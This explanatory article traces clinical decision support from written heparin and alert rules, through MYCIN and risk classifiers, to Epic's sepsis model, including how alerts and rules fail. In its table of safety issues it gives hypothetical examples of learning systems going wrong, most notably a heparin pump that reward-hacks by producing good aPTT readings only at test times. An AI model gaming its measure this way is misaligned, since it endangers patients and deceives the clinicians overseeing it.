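# Clinical decision support from fixed rules to learning, reward-driven systems, and the monitoring they need

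## What clinical decision support is and what was forecast for it in 2019

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information, warnings or recommendations to guide an individual patient's care. A familiar example is the message that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Other systems remind staff of a guideline or turn test results into a risk score. For decades, most of these systems followed rules that people had written. Then researchers began to build systems that learn from the records of past patients. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) forecast that this work would lead to software that pursues a goal, keeps learning while in use and eventually acts without a clinician's approval, and that such software may need more monitoring as a result.

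### One patient on heparin

Heparin slows blood clotting, and doctors often give it as a continuous infusion to patients with a clot in a deep vein. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets the clot grow, and patients respond quite differently to the same dose. Staff therefore track its effect with a blood test, the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which is the number of seconds a sample takes to clot. *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants* (Smythe, Priziola and colleagues, 2016) suggests testing every six hours until two consecutive results fall within the target range, then once a day. Laboratories use over 300 combinations of reagent and instrument, which give different readings for the same amount of heparin, so professional bodies advise each hospital to set its own target range.

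Under Downstate Health Sciences University's *Adult Heparin Protocols* (2026), a 70-kilogram man on an ordinary ward with a clot in his leg may get a first dose of 80 units per kilogram (5,600 units), then an infusion of 18 units per kilogram per hour, which rounds to 1,250 units an hour. If his aPTT six hours later is 52 seconds, below the hospital's goal of 60 to 90, the nurse finds the row for 45 to 60 seconds, raises the rate by 2 units per kilogram per hour, and orders another test in six hours.

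Software that follows that table is a rule-based system, meaning that people have written out its behaviour as explicit conditions and actions. Anyone can see why the rate went up, and also where the rules conflict or leave a gap. A result of exactly 60 seconds falls in two rows, one that raises the rate and one that leaves it alone. A result of exactly 100 falls in no row, because one row ends at 99 and the next begins above 100. A nurse would quickly resolve either case when it came up, but a programmer has to decide beforehand what the software should do.

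Rules also differ from place to place. Empendium's *Table 3.20-3. Protocol of IV unfractionated heparin dose adjustment based on aPTT*, a textbook version, leaves the infusion unchanged between 46 and 70 seconds, so the same reading would bring no change. Even good rules do not get every patient the right dose, which gave researchers a reason to try learning from data. Smythe and colleagues report that dosing tables get more patients to an adequate level of anticoagulation, but that more than a quarter of patients in clinical trials still had results outside the target range. At one hospital described in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, up to two-thirds of patients received a first dose that was not the best one for them.

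The most common product of that effort is a classifier, a model trained on labelled past cases to assign a new case to a category or give it a risk. *A Clinical Prediction Model to Predict Heparin Treatment Outcomes* describes a small neural network that predicts whether a patient's aPTT will be below, within or above the range. Its developers used labelled records from 3,607 patients in a public intensive-care database and 1,549 at a Beijing hospital. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted the aPTT itself, in seconds. Their best model used measurements and doses from twelve to two hours before the blood test. Its average error was about 1.9 seconds, but it was tested only on past records.

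A model of this sort could warn two hours early that the next result for the man on the ward would be too low. Choosing the new dose is a separate step, for which the developers of the 5,156-patient classifier added a module. The categories also reflect the practice of the laboratory they came from. Liu and colleagues counted 35 to 45 seconds as the therapeutic range. If Downstate adopted their cut-offs unchanged, the model would classify the man's 52 seconds as too much heparin, although Downstate's own protocol treats it as too little.

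A third approach, reinforcement learning, trains a system to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, applied it to heparin, and Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reused the reward from that earlier study:

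$$R = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}-60)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}-100)}} - 1$$

The formula gives almost exactly +1 when the aPTT is well inside 60 to 100 seconds and almost exactly −1 when it is well outside. It changes steeply between these values at each edge of the range. The man's 52 seconds scores −0.999, while a reading of 80 would score +1.

Lim and colleagues then used hourly records of 1,838 intensive-care patients. They defined a patient's state by sixteen measurements, such as weight, blood pressure and platelet count. The aPTT was not one of these and was used only in the reward. The possible actions were six dose bands, from no heparin to the highest fifth of doses. The algorithm learned to estimate the total future reward for each dose band in each state, with later hours counting slightly less than earlier ones. The resulting policy, which maps a patient's state to an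 action, excludes bands that clinicians rarely chose for similar patients, then picks the remaining band with the highest estimate.

People specified what counts as a good result, and the algorithm worked out the doses from that. Nobody wrote a rule for 52 seconds or labelled the correct dose. The resulting policy gave high doses more often than the clinicians in the records had. The reward cannot be used to judge whether this is good for patients, because it does not include bleeding. Lim and colleagues list the reliance on aPTT alone as a limitation.

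### How a system is built, whether it changes, and whether it acts

Lim and colleagues trained their reward-driven heparin policy on a fixed set of records and meant it to guide clinicians, so it is neither always learning nor autonomous. Nemati and colleagues called their framework "clinician-in-the-loop", as did Lin, Stanley and colleagues in a later heparin study, *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*. The term means that a person decides whether to apply a recommendation before the pump setting changes.

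Clinical decision support systems differ in three independent ways. The first is how people build them, either by writing rules or by training a model on labels or a reward. The second is whether they change in use. A locked system stays the same between released versions, while a continuously learning system changes its own behaviour based on data gathered in use. The third is whether they advise or act. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician approving it first.

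Autonomy and continuous learning can occur separately. A pump that applied Downstate's table to every laboratory result on its own would be autonomous without having learned anything. A classifier that retrained itself each night on the ward's latest results would be continuously learning, but it might only display a number on a screen.

These distinctions matter because each property brings a different risk. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that a system that only gives recommendations has relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas one with direct control can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. That assumes the person receiving the recommendation still checks it. With continuous learning, test results may not apply to the system on the ward next month, because it may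 have changed since it was tested. In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, a short follow-up to the forecast, Challen (2019) also distinguishes systems that developers retrain periodically from those that actively learn from previous decisions, and places autonomous decision-making further off than either.

### How to tell whether an alarm is any good

Most learned systems in hospitals so far estimate a risk or raise an alarm, and evaluations of them generally use the same four measures. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom (3%) have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

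Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, the alarm goes off for 24 of the 30 patients with sepsis and misses 6. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the alarm stays silent. At a specificity of 90%, it stays silent for 873 of the 970 patients without sepsis and goes off for 97. Staff therefore answer 121 alarms, of which 24 are true. The chance that a patient with an alarm has sepsis, called the positive predictive value, is about 20%.

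Four in five alarms are false, even though both headline percentages sound respectable, because the condition is rare. In a unit where 15% of patients have sepsis, the same software would produce 120 true alarms and 85 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of 59%. The effect also occurs outside hospitals. Challen reports that in preliminary results from a large Apple Watch study, follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of the small number of atrial fibrillation alerts.

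Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The sepsis alarm classifies 897 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would classify 970 correctly while missing every patient with sepsis.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Among patients given a 20% risk of sepsis, about one in five should have it, and the predicted risks across all 1,000 patients should add up to about 30 cases. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients well. If every predicted risk were halved, the total would drop to 15 cases, but the order of the patients would stay the same, and halving the alarm threshold too would produce the same 121 alarms. The error matters when a clinician uses the predicted risk itself, for instance to weigh a 10% risk of sepsis against the harm of a treatment.

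### The forecast

In January 2019, Challen and colleagues published their forecast in *BMJ Quality and Safety* as a chart of expected trends in machine-learning research. Grey boxes show tasks that rule-based systems already supported, while yellow and orange boxes show hypothetical, increasingly automated applications of machine learning. Early systems are reactive, and developers train them to classify patients using cases with known answers, so they can measure how often the systems are right. Later systems are proactive, reward-driven and continuously learning, and people judge them on outcomes. According to the caption, such systems may need more monitoring to ensure that they work as expected.

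A developer can test a classifier against settled diagnoses before release. But if a system chooses treatments and keeps changing, someone has to collect data on patient outcomes after release, because those outcomes are the evidence of how well it works.

Challen and colleagues attached eleven safety issues to this path.

| Term | Issue | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Distributional shift | The patients or data in use differ from those in training, and predictions become wrong. |
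| Short | Insensitivity to impact | Training counts all errors alike, although a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm. |
| Short | Black box decision-making | Nobody can inspect the reasons for a prediction, so faults show only in the outcome. |
| Short | Unsafe failure mode | The system gives a prediction despite missing data or very low confidence. |
| Medium | Automation complacency | Busy clinicians stop questioning a system that is usually right. |
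| Medium | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model trained on old records cannot adapt when, say, a drug is withdrawn. |
| Medium | Self-fulfilling prediction | A poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold curative treatment, which makes the prognosis come true. |
| Long | Negative side effects | An autonomous ventilator keeps oxygen levels up for now and damages the lungs over time. |
| Long | Reward hacking | A heparin pump produces a good aPTT at the moment of each test, without steady control in between. |
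| Long | Unsafe exploration | A heparin pump that is still learning starts to use dangerously large doses. |
| Long | Unscalable oversight | Supervision takes more time than people can give, as with an insulin pump that needs an exhaustive record of every meal. |

The long-term group comes from Amodei and colleagues, who described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Challen and colleagues kept four of the problems in this group and gave them medical examples, several based on the 2016 heparin study. They put the fifth, distributional shift, first on the short-term list and cited a real case that had already occurred, in which a model for predicting acute kidney injury gave more false positives as the condition became less common.

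The long-term issues were "merely theoretical in medicine", they wrote, though researchers had observed them in test environments for machine learning. They considered autonomous systems a long way from practical use, and gave closed-loop insulin pumps and ventilators directly controlled by learning algorithms as imagined examples. Their checklist for hospitals and developers includes questions about how staff will monitor a system and maintain it as predictions drift, but it covers only the short-term and medium-term issues.

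The forecast is therefore harder to check than it looks. It gives no dates for "short", "medium" and "long". The chart describes research, and a published dosing algorithm is very different from a pump running on a ward. It also puts reward-driven training, continuous learning and autonomy on a single path, although the heparin studies had already separated the first from the other two. A fair test of which parts have come true after seven years has to take each property separately, look at what hospitals use, and then check whether the monitoring has kept up.

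## Rule-based systems since the 1970s and how they fail

Rule-based systems are the oldest kind of clinical decision support that hospitals still use widely, and they ought to be the easiest to keep safe. Each rule has a known origin, as Challen points out, and ideally rests on published evidence. The same data always produce the same result. Yet hospitals have discovered rules that had stopped working years earlier.

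### From a patient's record to an alert

An event triggers a rule. The software then looks up data, tests a condition and, if the condition holds, carries out an action. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The hospital therefore wants patients who take the drug to have a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) every year.

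Suppose a woman started amiodarone in March 2008 and had her last TSH test that June. When her doctor opens her chart in September 2009, the software runs the rule. It finds amiodarone in her medication list, stored under the internal code 40, and reads the start date and the date of her last TSH result. The rule calls for a reminder if a patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test within the past year. She has taken the drug for 18 months and her last test was 15 months ago, so the software shows a reminder suggesting the test, and the doctor decides whether to order it.

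The rule searches for the number 40 rather than the word "amiodarone", and other staff maintain that number in another part of the system.

### How MYCIN chained rules and weighed evidence

The amiodarone reminder needs only one rule. MYCIN, a program Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, eventually had about 500. The conclusion of one rule could be a condition of another.

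In the simplest case given in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a program that knows A uses the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C" to conclude C. This is forward chaining, which works from the data towards a conclusion. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the question. In an example from an MIT lecture, the program has to identify a bacterium. It finds a rule that does this from the bacterium's shape, its reaction to a laboratory dye called the Gram stain, and whether it grows in oxygen. The program then tries to establish each of these facts by applying further rules or asking the physician. A physician using MYCIN could type "why" to ask why a question mattered.

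The experts who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers. The developers therefore attached a certainty factor to most rules, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To apply a rule, the program took the certainty of its weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. When two rules bore on the same conclusion, with certainties $X$ and $Y$, later versions of MYCIN combined them like this:

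$$
CF(X,Y)=\begin{cases}
X+Y(1-X) & \text{both positive}\\[4pt]
\dfrac{X+Y}{1-\min(|X|,|Y|)} & \text{opposite signs}\\[8pt]
-CF(-X,-Y) & \text{both negative}
\end{cases}
$$

In an invented example, three rules bear on whether the bacterium is *E. coli*. The first has a factor of 0.5, and its weakest condition has a certainty of 0.8, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second contributes 0.6. Together they give 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The third counts against *E. coli* and contributes −0.3, which brings the total to (0.76 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.66.

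MYCIN originally subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. If eight or nine rules had together raised a conclusion's certainty factor to 0.999, a single contrary rule at −0.8 cut it to 0.199, below the 0.2 cutoff for pursuing a conclusion. The formula for opposite signs, introduced in about 1977, fixed this problem and gave 0.995 for the same evidence.

Certainty factors also let weak evidence add up too quickly. Ten rules that each contribute only 0.2, for example, produce a certainty of 0.89. The factors also mixed probability with the harm of being wrong. In burned patients, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics, so its high factor reflected more than its likelihood. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks based on probability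 theory overcome many of these limitations. MYCIN's developers had kept the simpler scheme largely because its recommendations were good.

### Two early evaluations

A system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, developed at Leeds in England under the surgeon Tim de Dombal, used probabilities rather than rules. It drew on past patients for how often each symptom occurred with each disease, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each diagnosis for a new patient. If a quarter of past patients had appendicitis, the starting odds are 1 to 3. A symptom three times as common in patients with appendicitis as in the others raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A second symptom that is twice as common raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that symptoms occur independently among patients with appendicitis and among those without it, so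 the method overcounts the evidence from two symptoms that usually appear together. The Leeds system was an early relative of today's classifiers, since people supplied the cases and the method but did not write out what to conclude from each combination of symptoms.

De Dombal and his colleagues reported a test of their system on 304 patients in the *British Medical Journal* in 1972. They ran it while the patients were in hospital and compared its diagnoses with those of the most senior clinician to see each case. The system was right in 91.8% of cases and the clinicians in 79.6%.

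MYCIN's advice was harder to evaluate because doctors often disagree about the right antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the cause. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used expert judgement instead. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists at other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

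The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5% (range 42.5% to 62.5%), the actual treatments scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN chose a drug that covered the treatable cause in all ten cases, but so did three of the five specialists and the treating physicians. The treating physicians often prescribed several broad antibiotics where one or none would have been enough.

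This is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on a written case, but weaker evidence of how useful it would have been on a ward. The study used only ten cases, and the ratings measured agreement among experts, who split evenly over whether penicillin alone was acceptable for one patient. The researchers had also already gathered the facts that a physician would have had to type in. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program and whether it would improve care.

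Neither program became a standard part of hospital care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that MYCIN was never used routinely with patients, although its developers had built in explanations, spelling correction and abbreviated answers. The time a session took was probably one obstacle. In a sample session in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program asks about 50 questions before it lists the likely organisms, and more before it recommends a drug. The Leeds system likewise needed someone to record each patient's symptoms in a standard form and enter them.

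A check on a drug order avoids that work because the doctor is already entering the drug and the laboratory results are already in the record. In *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, a study at an outpatient clinic, a rule that compared drugs with laboratory values ran on 49% of medication orders and added less than two seconds on average. After the researchers switched the messages on, it displayed an alert in 11.8% of runs. Such checks spread as hospitals adopted electronic records. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 28 had alerts for drug interactions and 27 had alerts for allergies.

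### Better prescribing, with little evidence on patients' health

Kidney disease is a good test of these checks because failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose can become toxic. The correct adjustment depends on a laboratory value and a published table, so the task suits a fixed rule. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomised trials, most of which tested rule-based systems.

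Across the four trials that could be combined, appropriate dosing was 1.76 times as common with decision support as without it (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.74). In the raw totals, 53% of orders were appropriate with the software and 34% without. In one of these trials, by Terrell and colleagues, doses were excessive in 43% of cases with alerts and 74% without.

The four trials behind this average varied widely, with ratios from 1.20 to 3.00. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the effect a new hospital might see, ran from 0.75 to 4.14, and a ratio below 1 would mean that appropriate dosing became less common. Ismail and colleagues therefore rely more on the direction of the results, which favoured decision support in five of seven trials of dosing or prescribing.

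There is little evidence that decision support improved patients' health. Only one trial compared deaths, and it had 124 dialysis patients and one death in each group, far too few to detect a difference. In one trial, systolic blood pressure fell by 14.6 mmHg with decision support and 11.7 mmHg without it, while two others found no difference. In another, kidney function declined more slowly when staff helped practices use the software, but the comparison group also had the software, so the result supports the staff help rather than the software itself. Most of the trials were short and designed to detect changes in prescribing.

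The reviewers could not retrieve 75 of the 112 reports they sought, which is a serious weakness because the review's 20 trials may not represent the evidence well. They also found no fully published trial in which an AI-based system clearly improved patient safety more than well-designed rules did.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians followed the software's advice between 17% and 74% of the time in the kidney trials that measured this. One reason they don't follow advice is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unhelpful warnings begin to dismiss them without considering each one. Alert fatigue is roughly the opposite of automation complacency, in which people trust the software too much, but either can lead a clinician to miss an important case.

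Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied alerts in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023. The record system produced about 51 million alert events. Most stayed in the background, but 3.7 million interrupted someone's work, more than 20,000 a day. The researchers also analyzed overrides, meaning interruptions that the user neither accepted nor acknowledged, leaving out alerts for drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Users overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time.

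The most frequent alert prompted staff to verify the medications a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 299,523 times. Physicians and pharmacists share that task, and the alert interrupted physicians who opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It was triggered by diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the current admission, and users overrode it 98% of the time.

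When clinicians override an alert at a high rate, the alert seldom changes what they do, and someone should find out why. The clinicians are not necessarily careless, since an override can be the right decision. More specific alerts can be more effective. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of warnings about two blood thinners, clinicians changed the prescription in 34% of 243 encounters.

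Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. One of the kidney trials used a single cut-off for kidney function at first, and 32% of its alerts were false. One year after the team switched to a separate cut-off for each drug, the figure was 0.5%, according to *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of pharmacy alerts. Researchers stopped another trial early because its software wrongly flagged some drugs as unsafe in pregnancy and some patients as pregnant.

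### Rules that fail silently

Users can complain about false alerts but not missing ones, because they see only the alerts that appear.

In November 2009, the internal code for amiodarone at Brigham and Women's changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule that triggered thyroid test reminders for patients on the drug. A woman who started amiodarone in 2008 still had code 40 in her record, so her reminders continued. For a patient who started in 2010 and had code 7099, the software still searched for 40 and showed no reminder, however overdue the test was.

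This had no effect for the first year because the rule applied only to patients who had taken the drug for a year. Alerts then dwindled as patients with the old code stopped treatment and others started under the new one. In February 2013 Adam Wright, one of the investigators, was demonstrating the system when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

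That discovery led his team to graph all 201 active alerts in the outpatient record system. A reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test required by Massachusetts law had abruptly begun to appear less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Someone had added two conditions about the child's sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified which values should count, and the software treated both as false for every child. The official log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and the team couldn't reconstruct the edits because the automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained.

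The other two malfunctions that Wright and colleagues analysed produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, including reminders for mammograms and Pap smears in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a database fault after a server restart caused an outside drug-classification service to list no drugs as antiplatelets, the group that includes aspirin. The record system then recommended antiplatelet treatment for patients already taking it.

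| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders across the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Fault in an outside service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

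These figures count alerts, and one patient can generate many, so the number of patients who missed a test is much lower. Users reported the two floods of extra alerts almost immediately, but the two silent failures each lasted more than two years.

The problem was not limited to Brigham and Women's, which had built its own record system. In the survey, 27 of the 29 officers said their organisations had had malfunctions, and 18 named changed codes or data fields as a cause. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, while reviews of alert performance had revealed them at only 6. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey cannot show how common malfunctions are nationally, but later work supports the general pattern. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar causes across organisations and record systems.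 *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases. A common fault in these was a rule that counted forms of a drug that do not spread through the body.

### What alert counts can reveal

The missing alerts in the table are estimates, made with a method simple enough for most hospitals to use. Wright's team fitted a line to the daily alert counts from before and after each malfunction, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends. They used the line to estimate how many alerts a working rule would have produced during the malfunction. For amiodarone, the estimate was 33,293 alerts, but the system produced 23,519, so 9,774 were missing.

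Sudden changes, like the one in the lead reminder, are easy to see on such a graph. The slow decline of the amiodarone alert is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary variation from one week to the next. Statistical control charts can automate the comparison, but someone still has to investigate what they flag.

Override counts can also reveal a rule that no longer suits its hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides rose sharply in April 2023 for an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no logical error or software change. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and changed its precautions. Most of the overrides came from one site with complex patients and many new nurses, who considered the task the job of infection-control staff. The researchers recommended showing the alert only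 to those staff, without interrupting them.

A rule that is wrong from its first day produces no sudden change in the counts, so testing is needed too. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system that checks kidney-transplant patients' drugs against their laboratory results. Its developers tested it on fictitious and real patients before release and found that bugs made it miss 24% of the problems it should have caught. After repairs, it caught all of them in the test cases. Wright and colleagues also recommend retesting existing rules after every upgrade or edit. This might have caught the lead failure, because whoever caused it may have meant to edit a different rule.

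The amiodarone rule needed monitoring even though its logic was predictable. It ran exactly as written throughout the 39 months, but it failed because its result also depended on a drug code that other people could change. Someone reading the rule would not have found the fault without knowing about the new code.

Rules are quicker to change than trained models, which may be why developers still put rule engines inside some of the language-model agents of 2026. If a regulator withdraws a drug in the morning, a pharmacist can add a rule that blocks new orders by the afternoon. The developers of a trained model would have to retrain it or put a rule in front of it. But a faulty rule can be fixed quickly only if someone notices the fault. At Brigham and Women's, the amiodarone rule took a day to correct after its fault had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

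## Models trained on past patients: risk prediction in hospitals

People could write the amiodarone reminder as a rule because they could state exactly which patients needed a test. Nobody can write such an exact rule for sepsis, because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure all have other causes and appear in different combinations from one patient to the next. Waiting for clearer signs is dangerous because patients treated later are more likely to die. Researchers and companies therefore trained models to find the pattern in past records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these models, made by the records company Epic Systems, as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

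These models are classifiers trained by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Before training, people decide what counts as the outcome, when to make the prediction, which data to use and how to score errors. After training, they decide how high a risk must be to raise an alarm. Even a very large amount of data may not correct a mistake in any of these decisions.

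### What counts as sepsis, and when it began

Medical records don't state when sepsis began, so developers need a proxy for its onset. Epic used billing codes for its first model. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considered this definition of onset imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Many researchers use the Sepsis-3 definition instead. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if a patient had a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. The patient counted as having sepsis if their organ function score also clearly worsened at around the same time.

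A sepsis label based on cultures and antibiotics partly records when clinicians acted rather than when the illness began. If a patient had sepsis but nobody tested or treated her for it, she is labeled as not having it. A model trained on such labels learns to classify similar patients as not having sepsis, and an evaluation that uses them counts a correct alarm as a false one.

Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on how sepsis is defined. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture for a woman with pneumonia at noon, and at 3 p.m. a test shows that her kidneys are failing. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, so her sepsis starts at noon. Their version of SEP-1, the definition behind a US measure of hospital quality, requires signs of both inflammation and organ dysfunction, which puts the start at 3 p.m. An alarm at 1 p.m. is an hour late under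 Sepsis-3 and two hours early under SEP-1. Human reviewers often disagree about the starting time too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases.

Dutta and colleagues tested how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran Epic's newer model in shadow mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians, during 198,494 visits and stays at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of these under Sepsis-3, 1.2% under SEP-1 and 2.0% under a definition used for public-health surveillance. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly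 chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under SEP-1 and 0.85 under the surveillance definition.

### When to predict, and from what

Epic's models produce a new score every 15 minutes. At the University of Michigan, half of the patients in the 2026 study had at least 93 scores. An evaluator can check once per stay whether the score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or check for every score whether sepsis followed within a few hours.

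A sepsis model's alerts look much more accurate when counted per hospital stay than per score. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 13% to 26% of the stays that the model flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above those thresholds preceded sepsis within four hours. The per-stay figure is useful to a hospital that wants a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now needs the per-score figure. Many evaluations nevertheless judge a model per patient, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out.

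A model's inputs can also reflect what doctors already suspect. Epic's first model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards gives no warning, even though antibiotics appear highly predictive in the training data. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the scores from before treatment started. According to Dutta and colleagues, the first model's AUROC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

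### Counting the cost of errors

During training, the algorithm needs a number that measures how wrong each prediction is, called the loss. A standard choice for a risk $p$ is

$$L=-\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient had sepsis and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a 10% risk to a patient who has sepsis, the loss is 2.30. The same 10% for a patient without sepsis costs only 0.11. The algorithm looks for the settings that make the average loss over all patients as small as possible.

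This loss penalises confident errors but does not account for their consequences. Predicting a 90% risk for a healthy patient gives a loss of 2.30, the same as predicting the 10% risk for the septic patient. Challen and colleagues warned of this insensitivity to impact. They point out that dermatologists avoid it by over-diagnosing moles that might be malignant.

One remedy is to give sepsis cases extra weight in training, but this distorts the predicted risks. If each sepsis case counts 19 times, the model predicts a risk of about 37% for a patient whose true risk is 3%. Adding copies of rare cases to balance the data causes the same problem, and Challen and colleagues warn that the resulting model tends to over-diagnose the rare condition unless someone corrects it.

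It is usually cleaner to leave the risks alone and put the costs into the alarm threshold. Let $M$ be the harm an alarm prevents when the patient has sepsis, and $F$ the harm it does when the patient does not. An alarm is worthwhile if $pM$ exceeds $(1-p)F$, which gives a threshold of

$$p^*=\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If catching a case is worth 19 false alarms, the threshold is 5%. If it is worth only four, the threshold is 20%.

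The same reasoning can show whether a working alarm is worth having. At the best-balanced threshold that Dutta and colleagues report for Sepsis-3, the model would produce about 24 true and 187 false alarms per 1,000 visits or stays, or nearly eight false alarms for each true one, and miss 5 cases. A hospital that would accept up to 19 false alarms to catch one case would benefit from the alarm, while one that would accept only four would be better off without it. How many to accept is a judgement that has to account for both unnecessary antibiotics and the attention that false alarms take from other patients.

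Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk, so a hospital that wants alerts at 5% risk can't just set the threshold to 5. It can't copy another hospital's threshold either. In the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

### The first Epic model and its successor

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

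Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. At these rates, it would catch about 23 of 70 sepsis cases per 1,000 hospitalisations and raise about 170 false alarms.

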